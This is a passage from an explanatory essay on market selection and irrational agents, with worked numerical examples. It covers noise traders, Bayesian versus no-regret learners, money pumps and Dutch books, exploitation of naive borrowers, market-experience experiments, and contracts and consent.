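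Noise traders, who act on signals that carry no information about an asset's value, are another proposed exception. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1990 that such traders can earn higher expected returns than rational traders because they take more risk. In 1991 they added that noise traders as a group could come to dominate a market, even though each one is likely to do badly.

Blume and Easley object that the 1991 model keeps prices fixed. If noise traders owned most of the wealth, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders could profit from the errors. They also reject the claim about the group, using a model in which each trader bets on her own coin. Suppose the coins land heads 60 percent of the time and a winning bet pays double. Accurate traders put 60 percent of their wealth on heads, and noise traders put 90 percent on it. All traders reinvest everything.

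A noise trader's expected wealth grows by 16 percent per toss, and an accurate trader's by 4 percent. But a noise trader's typical wealth shrinks by about 25 percent per toss, while an accurate trader's grows by 2 percent. A few very lucky noise traders account for most of the group's expected wealth. An infinitely large group would always have enough of them to sustain the 16 percent growth, but even a group of a million would typically have nobody lucky enough to sustain it beyond about 50 tosses. The group's share of wealth then falls towards zero.

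Idiosyncratic risk does not slow a large population's growth, as shown earlier, because each of a lucky parent's offspring faces a separate risk, so good and bad luck cancel out within the growing family. Luck does not cancel out this way for a lucky trader, because all her dollars depend on the same toss, however many she has.

In an economy that grows without limit, attitudes to risk affect survival even if markets are complete. Leonid Kogan and colleagues, Hongjun Yan and others studied such economies. According to Blume and Easley, the survival index for traders with a constant coefficient of risk aversion r then has an extra term:

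s = ln β − I + (1 − r) · g

where g is the growth rate of the economy. Consider two equally patient traders in an economy that grows by 2 percent per period. The mistaken trader from the coin example has a coefficient of 1, so he loses 0.0204 through his beliefs and nothing through the extra term. An accurate trader with a coefficient of 3 loses 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 and vanishes. She expects to be richer later, and because her marginal utility falls quickly as her consumption rises, she has less reason to save.

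*Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms the market selection hypothesis in complete markets, but finds that habits can also affect survival. A person used to a certain standard of living may avoid risk more than she would based on her basic tastes alone.

Norman reports that Kogan and colleagues found that irrational traders who eventually vanish can still affect prices before they do. When the price is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by wealth, even a trader with little wealth can matter. Suppose a crash has a probability of 0.1 percent, but a trader with 1 percent of all wealth thinks it is 50 percent. If everyone else is accurate, a claim that pays a dollar in a crash costs about 0.6 cents, six times the correct price.

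Better information does not always give traders an advantage either. If prices reveal everything informed traders know, others can learn it from the prices. Blume and Easley cite a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders must pay for their information and uninformed traders do not vanish.

### Bayesian learners and no-regret learners

Traders rarely know the true probabilities at the start, so whether they keep their wealth depends largely on how they learn. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each model in a set, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

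Such a learner can discover the truth and still lose its wealth. Beker gives the example of a trader who starts out thinking that a fair coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Her estimate approaches 0.5 but is never exactly right. A rival who knew from the start that the coin was fair would gain a little from each of her errors, and these gains add up without limit. For the same reason, a trader who has to estimate two unknown numbers loses to one who has to estimate only one. The ratio of their wealth typically grows with the square root of time, so a thousandfold increase takes a million times as long.

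*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, a type of algorithm from computer science. An investor's regret is the log wealth she would have had with the best fixed division of her money, chosen in hindsight, minus her actual log wealth. Suppose 100 coin tosses produce 52 heads. The best fixed division would have been 52 percent on heads. An investor who always put 50 percent on heads has a regret of 0.08, and one who always put 60 percent on heads has a regret of 1.31. If they started with equal wealth, the difference of 1.23 is the logarithm of their wealth ratio, so the first is now 3.4 times as rich as the second.

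An algorithm is a no-regret learner if its regret per period falls towards zero for every sequence of outcomes. It needs no prior and does not assume that the probabilities stay the same. The simplest methods keep total regret after T periods below a multiple of √T, and better ones keep it below a multiple of ln T.

Low regret does not guarantee survival. Easley and colleagues prove that an investor survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. If her regret is ln T and a competitor's stays constant, the ratio of her wealth to the competitor's falls in proportion to 1/T. After a million periods, that ratio is about a millionth of its starting value, even though her regret per period is almost zero. The ratio would also fall toward zero against an investor whose regret was half of hers.

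Even an investor who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the observed frequencies differ from those probabilities by chance. Her expected regret approaches (S − 1)/2, where S is the number of states, so for a coin it is about 0.5.

A Bayesian whose prior contains finitely many models, including the true one, does almost as well. She invests as if she had divided her money among imaginary fund managers, one for each model, and left each manager's winnings in that fund. If she starts with ten equally likely models, the manager with the true model receives a tenth of her money, so she always has at least a tenth of the wealth she would have had if she had known the truth. Her regret exceeds an informed investor's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, and she drives out any no-regret learner whose regret keeps growing.

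The advantage disappears if the true model is missing from her prior. She then becomes certain of the closest wrong model and loses at a constant rate, so any no-regret learner eventually drives her out, though this can take a long time. Suppose her closest model gives a fair coin a 51 percent chance of heads. She can expect to stay ahead for about 52,000 tosses if her rival's regret is exactly ln T, and for about 25 million if it is √T.

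In one simulation, Easley and colleagues used two states with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The Bayesian's closest model used 0.8 and 0.2, while the no-regret learner's options included the true probabilities. During the first 10,000 periods, the Bayesian held at least half of the wealth about half of the time. In the second half of a million-period run, the no-regret learner held almost all of the wealth.

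Investors who make small errors in updating also lose their wealth, even if the errors average zero. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian who in each period gives slightly too much weight to new evidence and too little to old, or the reverse, with equal probability. If the errors are 10 percent, one in each direction multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so the weight typically halves about every 138 periods. Because she gradually forgets what she learned, recent chance events keep changing her beliefs, and the resulting losses continue indefinitely, though they may be tiny in each period.

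Even a perfect Bayesian can adapt slowly when the true probabilities change. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time for 10,000 tosses and 40 percent of the time afterwards. A Bayesian who considers both models becomes so sure of the first that she needs about another 10,000 tosses before she finds them equally likely. Easley and colleagues propose adding a small amount, 1/t² in period t, to each model's probability after every update, which keeps any model's probability from getting too close to zero. In the example, she would then need only about 230 tosses to find the models equally likely again. Her regret stays bounded if the true probabilities never change, and grows only logarithmically if they change a few times.

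To guard against a wrong prior, they propose running a no-regret algorithm in the background. The investor follows Bayes' rule until her results fall behind the algorithm's by more than chance could plausibly explain, then switches to the algorithm permanently. If her prior contains the truth, she almost never switches and her expected regret stays bounded. Otherwise, her regret grows only slightly faster than √T.

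These results apply to complete markets in which investors reinvest their winnings and ignore their own effect on prices. Easley and colleagues point out that a slow learner can survive where profits do not compound, as in many auctions. Where profits do compound, the results qualify premise 4 of the selection argument, because a trader who follows the rules of rational learning almost perfectly can lose everything to one who uses a cruder method.

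### A model of permanent coexistence

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, argues that selection may preserve irrational trading indefinitely. The model has disciplined traders and heuristic traders, who rely on emotion or follow trends. If x is the share of disciplined traders, their growth rates are

disciplined: a + b(1 − x) − κ₁

heuristic: c + dx − κ₂

where a and c are basic returns and κ₁ and κ₂ are costs. Disciplined traders gain from the pricing errors of heuristic traders, so b is positive. Heuristic traders gain from the more accurate prices and easier trading that disciplined traders provide, so d is positive too.

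In Zhang's numerical example, a, b and c are 1, d is 0.6, κ₁ is 0.4 and κ₂ is 0. Disciplined and heuristic traders grow equally fast when 37.5 percent of traders are disciplined. Whichever type falls below its share in this mixture grows faster, so the market always returns to it. Cheaper analysis raises the share of disciplined traders, but they take over only if their costs fall at least 0.6 below those of heuristic traders. If each type harms the other instead, the mixture is unstable, and whichever type starts above its threshold share takes over.

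The conclusion follows from assumed growth rates, which Zhang leaves to future work to derive from prices and test against data. In the market with logarithmic utility, the accurate trader gains 0.0204 per toss on the mistaken one whether the mistaken trader owns 1 percent of the wealth or 99 percent, so being rare does not help the mistaken trader. Coexistence would require a benefit that this market leaves out, such as lower costs for traders who do little research. If that benefit exists, heuristic trading may be a sensible way to save effort, as quick rules can be for animals.

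## Whether inconsistent preferences are exploited and eliminated

The market models above leave open what happens to traders who break the axioms. A common answer is that someone will exploit them until they run out of money.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay one unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C in exchange for A and one unit, then B for C and one unit, then A for B and one unit. The agent accepts all three offers and has A again, but is three units poorer. If it started with 100 units, it would have one left after 33 rounds of these trades.

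A Dutch book exploits incoherent beliefs in the same way. Suppose a bettor assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. She considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she assigned each a probability of 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. Only probabilities that add up to 1 protect her from a certain loss, and they do so even if they are inaccurate.

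In the lecture notes *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) describes two ways economists use examples of trades that exploit inconsistent consumers to rule out some preferences and beliefs. Some argue that the trades will bankrupt these consumers, who will therefore play no important part in the economy. Others argue that such trades are rare in practice, so the preferences that would lead to them must be rare too.

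Only the bankruptcy version is a selection argument. The other version assumes that people who could be exploited usually are. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) doubt this in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. They argue that obvious money pumps in ordinary life are usually found only in confidence tricks, and that people probably avoid those more through simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than through consistent preferences. Someone who never answers doorstep sellers won't lose anything to those sellers, even if her preferences are cyclic all her life.

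### From exploitation to selection

Money pumps eliminate inconsistent agents only under four conditions:

1. Someone offers the trades. This person must know the agent's preferences, have the goods available and expect enough profit to justify the effort.
2. The agent neither foresees the whole series of trades nor remembers the earlier ones.
3. The losses reduce the agent's long-run growth.
4. A consistent rival exists and can take the agent's place.

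Foresight can stop the pump even if the preferences stay cyclic. Suppose the agent knows that all three offers are coming, that refusing one ends the trading, and that once it has B, it will pay to swap B for A. When it has C, it therefore compares keeping C with ending up with A and two units less. It prefers C to A, so it refuses to trade C for B. The trader has earned one unit, and the agent got something it wanted in return. Memory can also help, since an agent could refuse to pay for anything it has already given away.

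The condition about growth is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the agent and a consistent rival each start with 100 units and earn 5 percent a year, and a trader pumps 3 units out of the agent at the end of every year. After t years the agent has

60 + 40 · 1.05ᵗ

and the rival has 100 · 1.05ᵗ. The agent always has more than 40 percent of the rival's wealth, because a fixed loss matters less and less as wealth grows. If the trader could take 3 percent of the agent's wealth each year, the agent would fall to 1 percent of the rival's wealth in about 151 years. A fixed loss of 3 units ruins only agents that start with less than 60 units, whose earnings are too small to cover it.

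### Selection theorems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the study of selection theorems partly to fill this gap. Money-pump and Dutch-book theorems typically show that any strategy not equivalent to maximising expected utility is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. Wentworth adds that, for selection to follow, the range of possible strategies must be rich enough to include the better one, and the selection process must be able to find it. The theorem's assumptions must also fit the process. If all these conditions hold, selection should produce agents that at least approximately maximise expected utility.

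The conditions matter because a dominated strategy can outgrow an undominated one. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common and three strategies multiply their users' wealth as follows.

| Strategy | Wet year | Dry year | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Q | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| R | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.92 |

Q dominates P, but neither P nor Q dominates R, because R does best in dry years. In a population that contains only P and R, P still takes over, and it declines only once somebody starts using Q. The Kelly rule avoids this difficulty, and Wentworth singles it out among existing results because it is a direct result about which bettors' wealth grows fastest.

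Most of the other theorems rely on hidden assumptions. One is that there is a resource like money, which the agent wants only for what it can obtain with it. Suppose a visitor to a fair pays three tokens for a ride that ends where it began. Her trades look like a money pump, but she has bought something she enjoys. An observer can call the three tokens a loss only if he knows that she did not want the ride for its own sake. Wentworth therefore considers the theorems easiest to apply to financial markets.

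Another assumption is that the agent has no internal state that affects its choices. Wentworth argues that without this assumption, the strategies that no other strategy dominates are those of a committee of utility maximisers, which need not behave like any single maximiser. He has proved this only for choices without risk.

A couple shares two apples and two pears, and they trade only if both agree. One cares only about apples, the other only about pears. They would refuse to swap their basket for three apples and one pear, and if they had that basket, they would refuse to swap it back. A single maximiser who refused both swaps would have to be indifferent between the two baskets, so it would trade the first for four apples and one pear, which is the second basket plus an apple. The couple refuses this trade too, so no single utility function fits their choices. Yet nobody can exploit them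 through a series of trades, because they only accept trades that leave neither of them with less of the fruit they care about. Wentworth believes that assumptions of this sort are the main reason the existing theorems fail for real agents, especially humans.

### How competition protects inconsistent traders

Exploitation also depends on how many people are trying to exploit the agent. Laibson imagines a person who thinks eating an apple will save her life and so values one at $10 million. Her mistake costs her nothing, because sellers in a competitive market charge everyone the same price for apples. If she thinks only one farm's apples will save her, the farmer can charge her far more.

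Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general result of this kind for people whose preferences change over time. Laibson's notes illustrate it with a man who consumes something on each of three days. Writing c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the amounts, he maximises

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) on day 1,

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ on day 2.

The agent starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. On day 1 he gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, and wrongly expects to do the same later. When day 2 comes, he gives day 3 only half the weight of day 2.

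| | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A dealer without competitors can offer the man the worst bundle he will accept. On day 1 the man wants equal amounts for the last two days and gives up about 0.17 units in total to get them. On day 2 he wants more that day, and gives up another 0.16 units to undo part of the first trade. He ends up with less on every day than he had at the start, so the two trades form a Dutch book.

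Competing dealers outbid one another until they exchange one unit on any day for one unit on any other day. The agent with inconsistent preferences still changes his mind and trades twice, but his total stays at 6 units. He cannot end up with less on every day than he started with, because his total would then be below 6. In this example, he returns exactly to his starting bundle.

Laibson and Yariv show that this protection holds in competitive equilibrium whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour. A man who correctly foresaw his change of mind would be safe even from the single dealer, because the cheapest bundle he would accept is the one he already has.

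The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that the utility of a plan is the sum of a separate term for each day. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* points out that a consumer with changing tastes is in general vulnerable to a money pump, and gives another condition that would protect her in a market. The theorem also requires trading to be cheap. *Safety in Markets* (2004), an earlier version of Yariv and Laibson's paper, found that when trades have costs, Dutch books become plausible, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

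Simple cases outside the theorem work similarly. If competing bookmakers sell the rain and dry-day tickets for 50 cents each, the incoherent bettor can buy one of each for $1 and get her dollar back. Traders competing to deal with the agent with cyclic preferences would cut their fee until it only covered the cost of making each swap. The agent would still pay that fee on every swap, so how fast it lost money would depend on how often it could trade.

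Competition does not prevent all harm. Suppose the man in Laibson's example starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. Competitive trading again leads him to consume 3, 2 and 1. This is not a Dutch book, since he consumes more on day 1. But by his preferences on each of the three days, he would have been better off without trading.

He also reaches day 3 with a third less than he would have had. An investor who behaved this way year after year would save less and lose wealth relative to more patient ones, but because of his impatience rather than his inconsistency. A consistent person with weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 on the logarithms of consumption on the three days would also consume 3, 2 and 1, without ever changing his mind. Selection on wealth would affect the two men identically. Yariv and Laibson make a similar point when they show that, under mild conditions, a standard time-consistent model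 can explain any profile of demands.

### Firms that profit from mistakes

The dealers in Laibson's example exchange goods at simple prices, but a lender in a credit market also designs the contract and can build it around the borrower's mistake. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) studies borrowers who underestimate how much they will want to postpone repayment. It finds that these borrowers borrow too much, pay large penalties for delay and suffer large welfare losses, even though lenders compete.

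Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka's *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* restates the model in a simple form, with a loan and two later repayment dates. When the borrower signs, she gives both repayments full weight. When the first date arrives, she gives the later repayment less weight. Suppose that this lower weight is 0.5, that a repayment of x gives her a disutility of x²/2, and that lenders themselves pay no interest. The table compares a borrower who knows that the weight will be 0.5 with one who expects it to be 0.51.

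| | Expects 0.5 | Expects 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 2 | 3 |
| Repayments she expects to make | 1, then 1 | 1.73, then 0 |
| Repayments she makes | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| Value of the contract as she signs it | 1 | 1.5 |
| Value given what she actually repays | 1 | 0.5 |

The second borrower's contract lets her choose between two repayment plans. On the first repayment date, paying 1.73 at once feels like a cost of 1.5. Paying 1 now and 2 later also feels like 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, so the slightest inducement makes her delay. When she signed, she expected to give the later cost a weight of 0.51, which would make the delayed plan feel like 1.52, so she expected to pay at once. Instead, she postpones paying 0.73 and later pays 2 for it.

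Her forecast was wrong by only 0.01, but her contract is worth half as much to her as the other borrower's. A lender could not attract her by offering the better contract, because she values it at 1 and believes her own is worth 1.5. Competition still drives lenders' profits to zero, since they lend 3 and get 3 back. Laibson and Yariv's theorem does not rule out this kind of harm, which comes from excessive borrowing and badly timed repayment rather than from a dealer's profit.

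Heidhues and colleagues also explain how firms can sustain profits despite competition. Suppose an account costs a bank €100 a year and brings in €300 in fees that naive customers overlook. Competing banks would then return the excess to customers by paying them €200 to open an account. However, the payment would also attract people who open accounts for the money and never use them. If opening an account takes no effort and such people make up more than two thirds of potential customers, any bank that pays a bonus makes a loss. Banks therefore offer free accounts with no bonus and earn €200 a year on each naive customer. The threat of arbitrage thus preserves the excess profits that arbitrage normally eliminates in financial theory.

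Heidhues and colleagues argue that such sums can be large, citing a study in which German banks earned €2,560 per customer a year from securities transactions. They calculate that, even with generous assumptions about costs, a bank would have to give each new customer more than €1,000 to return the excess.

Laibson describes a model he developed with Xavier Gabaix in which a company can't win customers by teaching them about a competitor's hidden fees. Suppose an account costs $100 to provide. Half of a bank's customers overlook a $60 fee, and the other half avoid it with $10 worth of effort. Competition lowers the opening price to $70, so the naive customers pay $130 while the others spend $80, including their effort. A bank without hidden fees has to charge $100, so a naive customer who learns about the fee does better to stay at her current bank and avoid the fee than to switch.

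Experiments on eBay suggest that buyers overlook such charges. In 80 auctions by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, which Laibson reports, items with free shipping brought in $7.54 on average, while those with a $3.99 shipping charge brought in $10.14 including shipping. Bidders lowered their bids by only $1.39 to allow for the $3.99 charge.

Naive customers therefore lose money in competitive markets, which supports the premise that inconsistency and error are expensive. But these losses do not necessarily eliminate anyone. The naive bank customer pays $50 a year more than the aware one, a fixed sum that hardly affects the growth of a large fortune. Most consumers also live on wages and do not reinvest everything they have, and a firm that ruins its customers loses the income they provide.

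### Whether market experience removes inconsistency

People who lose money through inconsistent choices may also learn to choose differently before selection can remove them. Many experiments on such learning use preference reversals. A participant sees two bets, a long shot with a small chance of a large prize and a safer bet with a large chance of a small prize. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone prices the long shot at £4 and the safer bet at £3. A trader can sell her the long shot for £4, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for £3, which leaves her with no bet and £1 less than she started with.

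Loomes and colleagues review experiments that exploited people's inconsistent preferences in this way. In a 1990 study by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, participants had to carry out cycles of trades that lost them money whenever the prices they gave conflicted with their choices. They quickly learned to give answers that could not be exploited, and did the same in new tasks. Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren later found similar effects in participants who lost nothing and learned about money pumps only through hypothetical examples. In both studies, people became more consistent through learning. Since few markets outside the laboratory contain money pumps, Loomes and colleagues doubt that the results explain everyday behaviour.

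Other experiments measure the gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up. Standard theory allows a small gap, but the experiments find a much larger one. In a related design, each participant receives one of two goods and can swap it for the other, and fewer people swap than the theory predicts.

In 2003 the economist John List reported a field experiment at a sports card market in which the most experienced dealers, who had typically made six or more trades a month for years, did not show this reluctance to trade. Trading might have changed them, or people who were never reluctant to trade might have become dealers. To separate these explanations, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, assigned market experience to participants himself. He found that experience alone can eliminate the reluctance, which suggests that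 people learn to overcome it.

What dealers learn may have little to do with their preferences. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which good one wants from uncertainty about trading, and conjecture that uncertainty about trading matters more. On that view, a newcomer may know which good she prefers but still keep the other because she distrusts the exchange.

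Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) raised another possibility in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, which they call shaping. People who are unsure what a good is worth to them may move their valuations towards the prices they have seen. Suppose five buyers bid £2, £3, £4, £5 and £9 in an auction where the price equals the second-highest bid. The price is £5, above the median bid of £4, so bids tend to rise in later rounds. In the matching auction for sellers, the price equals the second-lowest asking price, so asking prices tend to fall. The gap between buying and selling prices therefore shrinks without anyone discovering their true preferences.

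An experiment by Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler supports this explanation. In repeated ten-person auctions of coffee mugs, buyers' bids rose and sellers' asking prices fell when the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the price of the trade. When the ninth-ranked bid or asking price set it instead, bids fell and asking prices rose, so repetition widened the gap between them.

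In a 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues removed this bias by setting the price at the median. They divided 175 students into 33 groups and had each group trade two lotteries in six-round auctions. The long shot offered a 19 percent chance of £18, and the safer bet offered an 81 percent chance of £4. After the auctions, each student chose between the two lotteries.

The gap between buying and selling valuations shrank for both bets. In the sixth round, the gap was no longer statistically significant among the traders whose valuations set the price, but preference reversals persisted.

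| Choice and valuation | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, demanded more for the long shot | 49 | 42 |
| Chose the long shot, demanded more for the safer bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the safer bet, bid more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot, bid more for the safer bet | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose from 59 to 61 in the selling auctions and from 49 to 53 in the buying auctions. Experience thus reduced one anomaly in these people but left their reversals almost unchanged.

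Later experiments also give mixed results. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) tested whether repeated markets remove preference reversals and reached the conclusion in their title, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) separated the influence of price cues from the correction of costly errors and found that both manipulated price expectations and observed prices affected people's valuations. Even long experience does not remove every mistake. Loomes and colleagues note that List found professional sports card dealers making "more is less" errors, in which people value a collection less after someone adds to it.

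Loomes and colleagues explain why markets might correct some errors and leave others. If a buyer's true valuation is £3 but she bids £5 and pays £4, she loses £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £6, she buys nothing, and if it is £2, she gets a bargain. The same mistaken bid costs her nothing in either case, so the market gives her no reason to change it.

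## What enforceable contracts add to selection

An agent can resist exploitation and still do badly if nobody will make deals with it. Premise 5 of the selection argument is that growth depends partly on the consent of others where contracts are enforceable. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect of enforcement. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

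Now suppose both players sign a contract under which a court makes any defector pay the other player 3. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, with contract | 2 | 1 |

Without the contract, both players defect and earn 1, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. The contract makes cooperating the better choice in either case, so both cooperate and earn 3. Any payment above 2, the gain from cheating a cooperator, would have the same effect. As long as both players expect the court to act, neither has to pay.

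If each unit of payoff adds one percentage point to growth per round, the population of agents that contract with one another grows by 3 percent per round and the population of other agents by 1 percent. Starting from equal numbers, the contracting agents outnumber the others by about 7 to 1 after 100 rounds, even though the contracts have not changed what any agent wants.

### Set-up costs, cheats and free-riders

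That calculation assumes that contracts cost nothing to arrange and that everyone who signs one has the same intentions. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) drops both assumptions. In its model, some players propose a contract before a one-off prisoner's dilemma and pay to set it up. If the partner refuses, the two do not play and both earn nothing. If two proposers meet, each pays the set-up cost half the time.

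The table applies their model to the game above, with a set-up cost of 1 and a compensation payment of 3. Each row gives the average payoffs when half the population are proposers and half follow the rival strategy.

| Rival strategy | Proposers earn | Rivals earn |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors, who refuse contracts | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Fake committers, who sign and then defect | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Free-riders, who cooperate only under a contract and never propose one | 2.25 | 2 |
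| Cooperators, who always cooperate | 2.25 | 3 |

Proposers outgrow every rival except unconditional cooperators, who don't give up any payoff to arrange contracts. But defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, and proposers can then displace the defectors. Han and colleagues find such cycles in their model, though when arranging contracts reduces payoffs only slightly, proposers are in the majority most of the time.

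If the set-up cost in this game rises above 4/3, free-riders outgrow the proposers who pay for their contracts. Proposers can triple this limit to 4 by requiring partners to share the cost. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* considers proposers who must pay before they know whether the partner will sign. Paying this early would cut the proposers' average in the table's first row from 1.25 to 0.75, because they would lose 1 unit on every defector.

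Courts also have to be reasonably reliable. With a set-up cost of 1, proposers outgrow fake committers only if the expected compensation exceeds 2.25, so a court that awards 3 must enforce payment in more than three-quarters of cases of cheating.

Han and colleagues compare contracts with costly punishment, in which players give up some of their own payoff to harm defectors without a prior agreement. Punishment works better when arranging contracts greatly reduces payoffs, because it also harms free-riders. But punishers can also harm cooperators, whereas only players who accepted a contract can owe compensation.

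### Consent and the preferences of others

A contract requires both sides to agree, and this requirement leads to conclusion B. *No-Betting Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2012) gives a simple example of a deal. Mary and John each have a banana and a mango. Mary likes one banana as much as two mangos, and John likes one mango as much as two bananas. If Mary swaps her mango for John's banana, the value of her fruit to her rises from 3 mangos to 4, and the value of John's fruit to him rises from 3 bananas to 4.

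To make this deal, one of them has to find out what the other likes. If Mary offered John her banana for his mango, he would refuse, and she would be worse off if he accepted. If the fruit changes hands on different days, whoever delivers first must also trust the other person to deliver or the court to enforce the contract. Over many such exchanges, agents that learn what others want, offer it and keep their word gain wealth. Agents that misjudge their partners make few contracts, and those that break their contracts pay compensation.

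Consent guarantees Mary very little, however. She would be no worse off if she traded her mango for half a banana. If John knows this and she has nobody else to trade with, he can offer her just over half a banana and keep nearly all the gain. He must consider her preferences to find the lowest offer she will accept, but he need not care whether she benefits. Competition would protect her better than his knowledge of her tastes, since a rival could offer her more.

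### What voluntary exchange can achieve

The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which voluntary exchange leaves no mutual gains unused. Every good that people care about must have a market, everyone must take prices as given, traders must know what they are buying, nobody's consumption or production can affect others except through prices, and people must always want a little more of something. Any competitive equilibrium, in which prices balance supply and demand, is then Pareto-optimal. The theorem also assumes that people keep their contracts and do not steal, and that the set of traders is fixed, which would not be true among machines that copy themselves.

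To prove this, suppose bananas and mangos both cost $1. Mary and John each have $2 to spend, and she chooses two bananas while he chooses two mangos. If another division of the fruit made both of them better off, each new basket would have to cost more than $2, since otherwise they would have bought it already. Together the two baskets would cost more than $4, but the four pieces of fruit cost exactly $4, so no such division exists.

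When one person's actions harm another outside the market, the two may still be able to bargain. According to the Coase theorem, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the property rights at the start, provided that those rights are clear and enforceable, bargaining costs nothing, and both parties know the relevant facts. A stronger version adds that the outcome will be the same whoever starts with the rights, as long as people's wealth does not affect what they are willing to pay.

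For example, suppose smoke from a factory costs a laundry $500, and a filter would cost $300. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter to avoid paying $500 in damages. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry pays the factory between $300 and $500 to install the filter. The factory gets a filter in both cases, and the legal right determines only who pays for it.

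Whether the parties reach a deal depends on the conditions. If the factory has the right to pollute and the laundry can raise only $200, no deal takes place. If the smoke instead costs each of 500 neighbours $1, each would rather let the others pay for the filter, and arranging a contract among 500 people could cost more than the filter.

### Whose consent is unnecessary

An efficient outcome can be very unequal. If Mary owned all the fruit and John had nothing she wanted, he would get none through trade, and the result would still be Pareto-optimal. Others need an agent's agreement only if it has something to offer or withhold, so two farmers can bargain over a cow without considering what it prefers.

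Ownership also needs enforcement. If no court will stop Mary from taking John's banana, she does not need his consent. A right that costs 4 units to enforce gives little protection to a claim worth 3. An AI without legal standing has no claim it can enforce in court, and Salib and Goldstein's proposed contract rights would give it one.

What people consent to also depends on their alternatives. A worker who would otherwise go hungry may agree to almost any wage. Consent protects people only to the extent that they can predict how a contract will affect them, so it did not protect the borrowers described earlier, whose lenders designed contracts to exploit their mistakes.

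Contracts can also harm people who never signed them. The two firms in the earlier example of spiteful competition have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their combined output. When each produces 4 units, each earns 16. If each produced 3, the price would rise to 6 and each would earn 18, but either firm could then earn 20 by going back to 4 units, leaving the other with 15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforceable agreement to restrict output would solve it for the firms. They would gain 4 in total, while their customers would lose 14. Many countries prohibit such agreements for this reason.

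### Bets between people with opposed beliefs

A contract need not create anything of value, even when everyone affected has signed it. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Ann and Bob have $1 each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 probability that the price of oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bob thinks the probability is 1/3. Neither minds risk, so they bet their dollars against each other. Ann gets $2 if the price is above $100, and Bob gets $2 if it is below.

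Each now expects to have $1.33 instead of $1. Their expectations add up to $2.67, but they will have only $2 between them. Formally, the bet is the same kind of exchange as the fruit swap, with dollars in two possible futures in place of bananas and mangos, so it counts as an improvement under the first welfare theorem. But unlike Mary and John's tastes, Ann and Bob's beliefs about oil cannot both be right.

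Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they call no-betting Pareto dominance. A change passes if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs and there is some single set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it. Let p be the probability of a high oil price. Ann gains from the bet only if 2p is greater than 1, and Bob only if 2(1 − p) is greater than 1. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the test.

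A deal can pass the test even when the parties disagree. Gilboa and colleagues describe Ruth, who thinks her start-up has a 90 percent chance of success, and Tom, who invests $100,000 although he puts the chance at 10 percent. Tom would be even more willing to invest if he shared Ruth's optimism, so her beliefs can justify the deal for both.

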